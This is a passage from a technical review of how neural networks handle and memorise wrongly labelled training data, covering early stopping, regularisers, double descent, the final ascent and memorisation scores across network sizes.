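*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the proof to a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has one patch that indicates its class and one patch of random noise. By the end of the first stage, the network fits every correctly labelled example and assigns every mislabelled one to its true class. Later it fits some of the wrong labels using the noise patches of those examples, and its test error rises to at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. The rise in test error depends on an unusual test set, in which each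 noise patch is one from the training data with equally strong random noise added. These patches trigger what the network has memorised, and ordinary new images might not have this effect.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones when every update used the whole training set.

### What early stopping gains

If a network learns the rule first, an engineer can stop training before it memorises much. Baygorrea and Gomes measured how much stopping early helps by training a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, with random wrong labels, for 200 epochs. Each figure in the table is an average over ten runs.

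| Share of wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when the network had memorised 10% of wrong labels | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 11 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 12 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 12 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 10 | 20.0% |

When 40% of the labels were wrong, stopping training at the right time gained about 30 points without changing the network's size. At epoch 5 the network gave 96% of the mislabelled digits their true labels.

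Engineers rarely have correct labels to help them decide when to stop training, but when the label errors are random, they can choose a good stopping point without them. Baygorrea and Gomes checked accuracy on 1,000 held-out digits with equally noisy labels, stopped where it was highest, and lost at most 2 points of accuracy compared with the best epoch. Label Wave, from *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), needs no held-out data. It counts how many training examples change predicted class from one epoch to the next, and stops training when this count first reaches a low point. With its best settings, it lost about 1 point or less. Waiting for the training loss to level off lost between 12 and 65 points.

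Large networks may not need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, plus 1,400 cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". The networks had roughly 1, 10 or 100 weights per image. Small or shallow networks got worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they fitted the cars' labels. Larger and deeper convolutional networks did best after they had fitted every car's label, and lost little accuracy if training continued. The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead.

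They also analysed a simpler kind of model, which classifies a new input by its similarity to the training examples. Whether early stopping was necessary depended on the balance between the part of the similarity measure that captures the shared rule and the part that allows exceptions. With some balances, accuracy improved until the model had fitted every label. On the boundary between the two cases, a model that fitted every label had a lower test error than a model with any other balance, no matter when its training stopped. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not know how large networks come to behave like this.

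Their hypothesis that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping may be too broad. Jiang and colleagues trained Inception-ResNet-v2, a large, deep network, on labels with random errors, and its accuracy fell far below its peak. They used error rates of up to 80%, which could explain some of the difference. But if the hypothesis holds at least for moderate noise, the value of early stopping depends on network size, and small networks are the ones that need it.

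### Errors that are themselves a simple pattern

Systematic errors reinforce each other, whereas the argument for early stopping assumes that errors do not. In the coyote example, 160 of the 200 photographs taken in snow have the label "dog". Once a network gives every photograph a 76% probability of "coyote", the pulls over the whole dataset cancel out, but the snow photographs still pull towards "dog" with a total strength of 112 (200 × 0.76 − 40). Because these photographs all share the same cue, the network should learn the snow rule well before it memorises the 120 labels that do not fit it.

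An engineer could still stop training after the network has learned "coyote" and before it has learned the snow rule. The network would then give the same answers as the small network in that example, and would miss the same true exceptions if the animals in snow really were huskies. The right time to stop is hard to find because held-out photographs labelled by the same annotators contain the same error. As the network learns the snow rule, its accuracy on those photographs rises from 76% to 88%, so an engineer who relies on their labels would keep training.

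Baygorrea and Gomes give some evidence of how early a network can learn an error pattern. In one set of runs, they changed a share of each digit's labels to the next digit, so that some threes were labelled as fours. The table shows how often the network predicted the next digit after one epoch, averaged over all examples of each digit, whether or not they were mislabelled.

| Share of labels moved to the next digit | Images classified as the next digit after one epoch |
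|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 19.4% |

When 40% of the labels were wrong, the network repeated the annotators' mistake of naming the next digit on almost a fifth of the images before it had memorised any particular label. This fell to 0.6% when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits. Early stopping still worked in these runs because the true digit was always the most common label. Averaged over the four error rates, the last epoch was 18 points worse than the best one, while stopping by noisy held-out labels lost less than 1 point. At error rates above 50%, the next digit would be the most common label, and the network would learn the wrong rule first.

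### Regularisers compared

Regularisation constrains training to discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. Arpit and colleagues compared six kinds on CIFAR-10: dropout, dropout on the input pixels, random noise added to the pixels, random noise added to the hidden units, a penalty on large weights, and dropout combined with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on slightly altered images that it would otherwise get wrong. For each setting, they trained one network on random labels and another on the real ones. A good regulariser keeps training accuracy low on the random labels without lowering validation accuracy on the real ones.

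Dropout did best, especially when combined with adversarial training, reducing memorisation with little or no loss of validation accuracy. This shows that a change to training can affect noise and real data very differently. The comparison of capacities did not show that small size has this effect. However, no network in the comparison of regularisers was trained on correct and random labels together, and Arpit and colleagues did not repeat that comparison at different network sizes.

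They conclude that regularisers control the speed of memorisation, but not that regularisers prevent it. Similarly, in Harutyunyan and colleagues' demonstration, dropout did not stop the network from fitting random labels on 80% of its digits. Some regularisers hardly help. When Baygorrea and Gomes added a mild penalty on large weights, the average gap between the best and the last epoch shrank only from 40.3 to 39.5 points.

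Liu and colleagues designed a regulariser around the two stages of learning. It keeps a running average **t** of the network's past predictions for each training image, and adds this term to the loss, where **p** is the current prediction and λ sets the strength:

(λ/*n*) × sum over all images of log(1 − **p**·**t**).

The term is lowest when the network's predictions stay close to its earlier ones. For a mislabelled image, the average of those earlier predictions usually favours the true class, so the term opposes the pull of the wrong label. For a correctly labelled image, the term maintains a pull towards the label that would otherwise fade. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-34s on the CIFAR datasets and for a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Clothing1M.

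| Training labels | Standard training | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent 40% | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, random 40% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | 42.7% | 73.3% |
| Clothing1M | 69.1% | 72.9% |

These gains show that memorisation can do harm even in a network with hundreds of weights per image. This is compatible with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's findings, because the added term changes the whole course of training, while early stopping only picks a point along the usual course.

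The method works very well on class-dependent errors, but at a 40% error rate the correct label is still the most common in every class, so the early predictions are mostly right. If the network learns an error pattern early, the running average will contain that error and the added term will help preserve it. This may be one reason the gain on Clothing1M is smaller, as it was with LIMIT.

### Choosing models that resist memorisation

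A practical alternative to assuming that small networks are safer is to measure how readily each candidate memorises. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, propose a measure called susceptibility. At regular points in training, they copy the network, train the copy for one step on a small batch of images with random labels, and record how far its loss on that batch falls. Susceptibility is the average fall so far:

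ζ(*t*) = (1/*t*) × sum over τ = 1 … *t* of [loss before the step − loss after the step].

A network with low susceptibility hardly changes its answers after being trained on a test batch with random labels. Measuring susceptibility therefore doesn't require knowing which of the original training labels are wrong. Across convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, from a five-layer design to EfficientNet, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels that the networks had fitted.

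Forouzesh and colleagues look for networks that combine low susceptibility with high training accuracy, using the average of each as the cut-off. They require high accuracy because a network that gives every image the same answer also has low susceptibility.

| Training accuracy | Susceptibility | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 76.0% |
| High | High | 70.6% |
| Low | Low | 52.5% |
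| Low | High | 58.2% |

The two lower rows show that resistance to memorisation is of little use in a network that has not learned much. A network too small to fit the correct labels could be in this group. Among networks with high training accuracy, those with low susceptibility also did better on three datasets with real labelling errors, by 3.9 points on Clothing1M, 3.9 on a set of animal photographs and 1.8 on Wei and colleagues' human labels for CIFAR-10.

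Because the test batch has random labels, susceptibility measures how easily a network memorises. It is unlikely to detect a systematic error, since a network that has learned to label coyotes in snow as dogs may still resist random labels. Memorising wrong labels also does not always lower accuracy. With only 10% label noise, Forouzesh and colleagues found networks that had memorised every wrong label and still scored highly on the test set, while some that had memorised less did no better.

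### Early learning in transformers

Researchers have since found the same order of learning in language models. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct first digit of the sum for nearly all of the mislabelled problems, although they had never seen the correct answers to those problems. After step 5,000 they began to give the wrong digits from the training data instead. Du and colleagues do not claim that this order is universal, and they cite grokking, in which a network memorises its training set long before it learns the rule.

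Pretrained models already have much of what they need for a new task, which could make the first stage shorter. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews earlier work on this. Tänzer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on text in which some labels for names were wrong. They found that the model fitted the general pattern, settled for a while, and then memorised the wrong labels. The settling phase should make early stopping easier, because the exact stopping point matters less.

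The same review reports that Kim and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning all of a pretrained model's weights with adjusting or adding only a few. With label noise of 20–60%, the restricted methods were generally more robust, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a limited capacity to memorise. This supports the idea that limiting capacity can protect a model from wrong labels, but these methods limit only what the model can learn from the new labels. The model keeps everything that a large network learned in pretraining, whereas a smaller pretrained model would have less of that knowledge to rely on.

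## The view that larger networks fit wrong labels and still learn the rule

Early stopping and restricted fine-tuning protect a model by keeping it from fitting wrong labels. A large enough network may not need this protection, if it can fit every wrong label and still give the right answer on new examples. Arpit and colleagues suggested that spare capacity makes this possible. In most later experiments, among networks big enough to fit the whole training set, the bigger ones did better. The main exceptions come from datasets with many wrong labels for their size. Almost all the evidence on both sides concerns random errors.

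### Double descent

In classical theory, an intermediate size is best because test error should fall and then rise as a model grows. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that test error in image classifiers and translation models then falls again as the model grows further, a pattern called *double descent*. The peak between the two falls comes at roughly the size where a network can only just fit every training label, called the interpolation threshold. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to about three decades before deep-learning researchers took it up.

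Linear regression shows why wrong labels produce a peak. Suppose a model has *p* weights and *n* training labels, each with a random error of variance σ². If *p* is much smaller than *n*, the model has to average over many labels, so most of the errors cancel. If *p* equals *n*, exactly one set of weights fits every label, and the model has to use it however extreme the weights are. If *p* is larger, many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest. When the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, label errors add this much to the expected test error:

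σ²*p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) if *p* < *n* − 1, and σ²*n*/(*p* − *n* − 1) if *p* > *n* + 1.

The table gives the result for 100 training labels.

| Number of weights | Test error due to label noise, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

Noisier labels raise the error at every size, but by far the most near the threshold. A forum post, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, gives a similar explanation for neural networks. Near the threshold, only one function fits all the noise, so training has to arrive at that one. A larger network can fit the noise in many ways, and training tends to find a simple one.

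In one of their main comparisons, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the labels wrong. They found that the peak in test error grew with the share of wrong labels. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports the same result for CIFAR-10 with 10% and 20% label noise, along with a shift in the peak to wider networks, since noisier labels are harder to fit. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that test error on MNIST simply fell with width until wrong labels were added. Label noise isn't always necessary, however, as Gamba, Englesson and colleagues found a peak on CIFAR-100 with its original labels in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022).

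### Small and large relative to the peak

Either a small network or a large one can do better, depending on where they lie relative to the peak. If neither can fit all the training labels, the larger one is closer to the peak and may do worse. If the smaller one is at the peak, the larger one should do better. If they lie on opposite sides, the result depends on how far each is from the peak and how low the curve falls on each side.

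The number of weights does not settle where a network lies. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure what a training procedure *T* can fit. Its effective model complexity is the largest number of examples on which it still reaches almost zero training error:

EMC(*T*) = max { *n* : average training error of *T* on *n* examples ≤ ε }.

"Deep Double Descent" conjectures that test error peaks when the size of the training set is close to the largest number of examples that the training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises that number, and noisier labels lower it. A network of fixed size can therefore pass through the peak during training, and extra data can move a network that was past the peak back to it. In some of the paper's experiments, even quadrupling the training set raised test error.

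*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that stopping training early is one reason why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find a peak.

The peak in the error curve is unlikely to explain why the larger ImageNet classifiers in Northcutt and colleagues' comparison did worse on the correctable images. If the classifiers had been on the rising part of the curve, the larger ones should have done worse on the whole validation set, but they did better, even with corrected labels.

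### Modular addition with wrong answers

Arithmetic is a useful test of this view because researchers know the rule exactly. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Linyu Liu and Pinyan Lu trained networks to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112. They used half of the 113² = 12,769 possible problems for training and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. The networks had one hidden layer, with nine widths from 17 to 4,097 units, which gave them between about 0.9 and 218 weights for each training answer.

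Test error followed a double descent curve. Past the threshold, the networks fitted every wrong answer, yet the larger ones did at least as well on unseen problems as the smaller ones. The result held for subtraction and multiplication, for three training algorithms, and for training sets containing 40% to 60% of the problems.

Networks below the threshold often gave the true answer even to problems with a wrong training label, as supporters of small networks expect. Stronger weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, moved the threshold to larger widths, so some of the larger networks often gave the true answer too. Liu and Lu therefore say that stronger regularisation can help when memorisation is unwanted.

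However, being unable to fit the errors did not always help. Liu and Lu also trained networks that had to give *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* the same answer. These networks could not fit random errors that differed between the two orders, and their test accuracy varied irregularly with width. Accuracy improved steadily with width when they made the errors the same in both orders, which let wide networks memorise them. Stronger weight decay also helped, by making the networks ignore the errors.

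### Wrong answers fitted first

The networks in these experiments began to fit wrong answers slightly before correct ones, the reverse of the order that Arpit and colleagues found. Liu and Lu attribute this to full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set. If **g**ʷ is the sum of the gradients from the wrong answers and **g**ᶜ the sum from the correct ones, a small update reduces the loss per wrong answer at a rate proportional to

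**g**ʷ · (**g**ʷ + **g**ᶜ) / number of wrong answers.

The rate for correct answers has **g**ᶜ in place of the first **g**ʷ, and its divisor is the number of correct answers. Early in training, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive. There were fewer wrong answers, so each could receive a larger share of the progress. With small batches, the push towards any one wrong answer is less steady, so the effect should weaken or disappear.

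A check on MNIST does not show that the effect extends to images, because the network matched wrong labels about as often as it would have without memorising any. After one epoch, which is a single update in full-batch training, it matched 2.9% of the correct labels and 10.9% of the wrong ones. A network that predicts the true digit 2.9% of the time predicts one of the nine wrong digits the other 97.1%, so it would match a random wrong label by chance in 97.1/9 = 10.8% of cases. After the second epoch, it matched 46.3% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, and the same calculation gives 6.0%.

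On the arithmetic problems, the networks quickly reached perfect training accuracy but improved on unseen problems only much later, as in grokking. Stopping training early would have produced a network that had memorised many answers but not yet learned to add.

### Recovering the rule with a frequency filter

With a large share of wrong answers, even the wide networks often gave wrong answers to new problems. Liu and Lu found that these networks had nevertheless learned the rule. To show this, they used a known solution to modular addition in which the weights form waves. The weights into each hidden unit rise and fall with *a* and *b* as cosine waves of a single frequency ω, and the weights out of it do the same with the candidate answer *c*. Together the units contribute terms of the form

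cos(2πω(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which are largest when *c* is the correct sum. A wrong *c* may come close at one frequency, but it does not do so at all of them, so adding up many frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

Their filter finds the strongest frequency in each unit's outgoing weights, keeps that frequency in all of the unit's weights, and deletes everything else. When they applied it to networks trained with 80% wrong answers, test accuracy became nearly perfect. The deleted parts, run as a separate network, still reproduced wrong training answers but performed poorly on new problems. They also tried a simpler version on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. The transformer's accuracy on unseen problems rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong training answers it reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%.

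The filter requires knowing the mathematical form of the rule, which an engineer would not know for a set of photographs with some wrong labels. Liu and Lu also tried a method that does not require this knowledge, deleting whole units based on how much each could affect the output. This improved accuracy much less, so the rule and the memorised errors seem to be spread over the same units.

The filter also works because the errors were random. Even with 80% noise, a problem's label was 28 times as likely to be the correct answer as any particular wrong answer. If every wrong answer had been one too high, the errors would have formed shifted waves of the same frequencies, and the filter would have kept them.

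### Memorised answers that rely on the rule

Du and colleagues also found a close connection between memorised errors and the rule in small transformers that had learned four-digit addition from examples with 5% wrong answers. The models repeated the wrong answers they had memorised, but they still computed the correct ones in earlier layers. The researchers read out the first digit of the answer that each layer would give if it were the last. One layer before the end, this digit was correct for about 50% of the mislabelled problems and matched the memorised answer for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

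A second task tested whether memorised answers depend on the steps of the reasoning. Models learned invented facts about people and then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model has to work out who the mentor is to answer a new question, but it could skip that step when repeating a memorised wrong answer. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the model's internal activity, the model got worse at both, though the effect on memorised answers was smaller. Most of the connections that the model used for new questions were also among those it used for memorised ones.

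The addition model memorised mislabelled examples through small changes to units that were already useful. In one training example, 3536 + 4028 was labelled 6108 instead of 7564. On this problem, the activity of the most influential unit fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its broad pattern of activity across other problems stayed the same. When the researchers restored the units' earlier activity, the model reproduced far fewer memorised answers, and its accuracy on new problems returned to 100%.

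The models needed enough capacity to both memorise the wrong answers and learn the rule. On the questions about people, a four-layer model, the size that had worked for addition, got only 68% of new questions right when 10% of the training answers were wrong. Its accuracy fell as the error rate rose, which fits Arpit and colleagues' suggestion about spare capacity. Du and colleagues also trained a half-billion-parameter model from scratch on the addition task, and it too computed the correct answer before replacing it with the memorised one. They tested error rates only up to 10%, and they expect the rule to break down at much higher rates.

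Fitting wrong labels can also harm a network in ways that test accuracy doesn't show. Gamba and colleagues found that very large image networks gave a memorised wrong label to the training image and to a wide range of images close to it. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that fitting wrong labels makes networks much easier to fool with small deliberate changes to an image, even when ordinary test error grows slowly.

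### When test error rises again

The second descent does not always continue. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that when label noise is high enough relative to the size of the dataset, test loss rises again in the widest networks. They call this the final ascent. The table shows how changing one condition at a time could produce it.

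| Training labels | No final ascent | Final ascent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random noise, 10,000 images | Weight penalty of 0.0005 | Weight penalty of 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random noise | 10,000 images | 2,500 images |
| MNIST, 60% random noise | 30,000 images | 3,000 images |
| CIFAR-10, 40% noise, 50,000 images | Random errors | Class-dependent errors |

A stronger penalty on large weights, a common defence against label noise, made the final ascent worse because it mainly helped networks of intermediate width, leaving the widest ones further behind. The regulariser that Liu, Razavian and colleagues designed for noisy labels had a similar effect. The final ascent appeared with this regulariser at 40% random noise on the whole of CIFAR-10, but did not appear without it even at 60% noise when training on a fifth of the images.

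Xue and colleagues explain the final ascent with a linear network that has *d* inputs and *n* training examples. The first layer stays random, and training adjusts only the second. What matters is the noise-to-sample-size ratio,

κ = σ²*d*/*n*.

In the limit of very many examples per input, their result has a simple form. For each direction in the input space, the trained network recovers some share *f* of the true signal and absorbs a matching share of the noise, so its expected loss is

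(1 − *f*)² + κ*f*², with *f* = *s*/(*s* + λ₀).

Here λ₀ is the strength of the penalty, adjusted for the amount of data, and *s* is how strongly the first layer passes on that direction. Widening the network increases *s*, so *f* approaches 1. But the loss is lowest at *f* = 1/(1 + κ), so a very wide network absorbs too much noise.

In this model, the final ascent occurs only because the penalty stays fixed as the network grows. The table applies the formulas to κ = 0.5, first with λ₀ fixed at 1 and then with λ₀ equal to half the number of units per input. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1.

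| Hidden units per input | Loss with fixed penalty | Loss with penalty that grows with width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

With the growing penalty, wider networks are never worse. No network in this model can have a loss below κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.33 here, and very wide networks with the right penalty come closest to it. The theory therefore shows a risk in widening a network without retuning its regularisation, but gives no reason to prefer small networks.

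It is less clear whether retuning the penalty would remove the final ascent in real networks. Xue and colleagues kept the penalty fixed along each curve, though they cite earlier work in which tuning it for each width removed the double descent peak. They also removed a random share of the weights before training. In their theory this is equivalent to a stronger penalty, but in practice it reached a lower loss than any penalty they tested. The best networks were wide ones with most of their weights removed.

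### Overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, tested whether overfitting is benign in ordinary image networks, by which they mean that performance on held-out images does not drop as the network fits more of its training set. It was benign for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which fitted every original label within 200 epochs. It was not for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, whose loss on held-out images was lowest partway through training.

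They suggest that ImageNet's wrong labels did the damage because the network had too few weights for the number of images. ResNet-18 has more than 200 weights per CIFAR-10 image, while ResNet-50 has only about 20 per ImageNet image. To support this, they proved a theorem about a linear classifier and two clouds of points, a setting much like the one that Liu, Razavian and colleagues studied. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong and there are *r* weights per example, a classifier that fits every label has an error on new, correctly labelled points of at least

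min { 2.3%, (ρ/*cr*) × e^(−*cr*/ρ) },

where *c* is a constant. More data does not lower this limit if *r* stays the same. If all the labels are correct, or if training stops at the right time, the error shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

The proof uses the average of the mislabelled points from one cloud. A classifier that fits their labels puts all of these points on the wrong side of its boundary, so their average is on the wrong side too. The points' random displacements mostly cancel, so the average lies only about σ√(*r*/ρ) from the centre of the cloud, where σ is now the typical displacement in each dimension. The boundary must therefore pass within that distance of the centre, and some new points from the cloud will fall on the wrong side. With more weights per example, the average can lie further from the centre, and so can the boundary.

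Wen and colleagues then gave 20% of CIFAR-10's images random labels and trained 16-layer ResNets of seven widths, the widest with four times as many channels as the narrowest. Wider networks had higher accuracy at the end of training, as the theorem suggests. But accuracy at the best epoch hardly depended on width, so extra width helped mainly by making up for training too long. This is consistent with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's finding that small networks need early stopping more than large ones.

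The theorem explains ImageNet less well. If having too few weights caused the damage, a larger network should lose less accuracy in long training. But in Beyer and colleagues' very long training runs, ResNet-152 lost more accuracy than ResNet-50, although it has more than twice as many weights. ResNet-152 is deeper than ResNet-50, not wider, so the comparison doesn't directly test the effect Wen and colleagues measured.

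### Why the findings differ

Wen and colleagues found that wider networks did better with label noise, while Xue and colleagues found that the widest did worse, but the two groups mostly studied different conditions. Wen and colleagues used 20% random noise, all 50,000 images and a weight penalty of 0.0005. At that noise level and penalty, Xue and colleagues found no final ascent either, even with a fifth of the images. Xue and colleagues also mainly measured loss, which can rise when a network becomes more confident in its mistakes, even if it doesn't make more of them.

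The arithmetic results are harder to reconcile with the final ascent. Liu and Lu trained networks on fewer than 6,400 answers, up to 80% of them wrong, and still found no decline in accuracy at the largest widths. Networks may separate an exact rule from noise more easily than they separate the looser patterns in photographs. Their widest networks also had only about as many weights per label as a ResNet-18 has on CIFAR-10, so a decline might appear at greater widths.

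Spare capacity only helps a network store exceptions to whatever rule it learns, so a larger network may still learn a wrong rule, such as the snow rule in the coyote example.

The few experiments with systematic errors are less favourable to large networks. On CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues found a final ascent with 30% class-dependent noise, in which trucks were labelled as automobiles and cats and dogs swapped labels. On CIFAR-100, they found no clear difference between random and class-dependent noise. The number of wrong CIFAR-10 labels is unclear, because they describe the noise level as a share of the whole training set, but only five of the ten classes had wrong labels. If that description is literal, 60% of the labels in those classes were wrong, and networks would learn the errors as the rule. In the usual version of this noise, 30% of the labels in each affected class are wrong,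 so the correct label remains the most common.

They also tested real errors, using the photographs of cars that Jiang and colleagues collected from the web. After leaving out files they could not download or open, they had training sets with 29% and 71% wrong labels. Because the width of Inception-ResNet-v2 is hard to change, they trained it with different shares of its weights removed at random. On both sets the test loss was lowest with some of the weights removed, so limiting capacity helped to some extent with real errors, even in a large network.

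## Which mislabelled examples are memorised more as networks grow

Most of the experiments described so far counted how many wrong labels a network fitted. To follow a particular wrong label as networks grow, researchers can use the memorisation score, which is how much more often networks predict an example's label when they have trained on that example than when they haven't. Lim and colleagues used this score to study human labelling errors. By this measure, the deepest networks tested on CIFAR-100 memorise slightly less on average than medium-sized ones, but they memorise many ambiguous and mislabelled images more. Some of that increase comes from better recognition, because a deeper network is less likely to guess the wrong label for an image it hasn't seen, and this raises the score.

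### How the score works

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the score of example *i*, with image *xᵢ* and given label *yᵢ*, in a training set *S*:

mem(*i*) = P(network trained on *S* predicts *yᵢ* for *xᵢ*) − P(network trained on *S* without example *i* predicts *yᵢ* for *xᵢ*).

The probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if its score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5. The expected score, averaged over all examples, equals the expected gap between accuracy on the training set and on new data.

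An exact calculation would require retraining the network without each example in turn. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, introduced an estimate that takes less computation. Researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data and, for each example, compare the networks that trained on it with those that did not. With 400 subsets that each contain 70% of the data, about 280 networks train on a given image and about 120 do not. The figures below are invented and describe photographs of coyotes labelled "dog".

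| Photograph and network | "Dog" when trained on it | "Dog" when left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental error, large network | 280 of 280 | 6 of 120 | 0.95 |
| Accidental error, network too small to fit it | 42 of 280 | 6 of 120 | 0.10 |
| Coyote in snow, network that has learned the snow rule | 280 of 280 | 114 of 120 | 0.05 |

The last two scores are similar, although one network resists the wrong label and the other has learned the error.

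With 120 networks in the left-out group, chance can shift an estimated score by about 0.05. Training on smaller subsets can also raise the estimate. If an image has one near-copy in the dataset and resembles nothing else, about 70% of the networks trained without the image will still have trained on the copy. The estimated score is then about 0.3, while the exact score would be close to zero.

### Why an accurate network may have to memorise

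Feldman argues that memorising rare examples can be necessary for the best accuracy. He treats each class as a mixture of groups, such as photographs of different bird species, in foliage or in the sky, close up or far away. In a long-tailed dataset, many groups are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each.

Suppose the training set has only one example from a group, and its label cannot be worked out from the other groups. If the group makes up about 1/*n* of the data, where *n* is the size of the training set, memorising the label noticeably improves accuracy on new examples. If the group is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. A learner cannot tell from one example how rare the group is, so it does best by memorising the label in both cases.

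The main theorem puts a price on failing to do this:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of single examples not fitted,

where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] and α is the frequency of a group. A group appears exactly once among *n* examples with probability *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the groups that did appear exactly once.

Feldman considers *n* = 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and not fitting one of them lowers accuracy by about 0.47/*n*. Fitting none of them would lower accuracy by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the loss to about 7 points. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15% in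 this example.

The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. Suppose the given label of a single example is more likely to be correct than any other label, by a margin κ. The loss in accuracy from not fitting it is then multiplied by κ. If annotators are right about such examples 80% of the time, and the most likely alternative is right 10% of the time, κ is 0.7 and memorising still helps. A fifth of the memorised labels will be wrong, and the network will probably misclassify new examples from the same groups as the mislabelled ones. It cannot memorise only the correct labels because, as Usynin and colleagues note, mislabelled examples look statistically the same during training as useful examples of rare groups.

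This does not justify memorising every wrong label. If a mislabelled image belongs to a group with many other examples, the network can infer the correct label from those, and Feldman says that memorising the wrong label can do harm. He assumes that most benchmark datasets have few errors and that these are mainly on unusual examples. This assumption fits poorly with Wei and colleagues' crowd labels, 18% of which were wrong, and whose annotators often confused two common classes, trucks and automobiles.

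Real data provides evidence for the argument. Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorise outliers and wrong labels, but also examples that considerably improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of their features. Feldman also cites differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the network. It reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Private training restricts learning in other ways too, so reduced memorisation may account for only part of that loss.

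*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* tests this more directly with its penalty on memorisation. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points. But in a version of ImageNet where some classes had few training images, networks with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. The penalty also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, partly because some of its test images are near-copies of training images, so memorisation improves test accuracy. These results support Feldman's view that memorisation is most useful where examples are scarce.

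### Average memorisation peaks at a medium depth

Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, measured how the score changes with network size. For each of seven ResNet depths, from 8 to 110 layers, they trained networks on 400 random subsets of CIFAR-100, each containing 70% of the training images. They added no artificial errors, so any wrong labels were already in the dataset. Even the deepest network is fairly small, since the standard ResNet-110 for CIFAR images has about 1.7 million weights, compared with 12 million in the ResNet-18 that Northcutt and colleagues tested on ImageNet.

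The average score rose up to ResNet-20 and then fell slightly. Up to that depth, extra layers improved the fit to the training images faster than accuracy on the left-out ones. Once the networks fitted almost every training label, only accuracy on left-out images could still improve, so the gap between the two shrank. The accuracies below, which Lukasik and colleagues report separately, show a similar pattern.

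| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| ResNet-14 | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 67% | 23 points |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| ResNet-56 | 100% | 71% | 29 points |
| ResNet-110 | 100% | 73% | 27 points |

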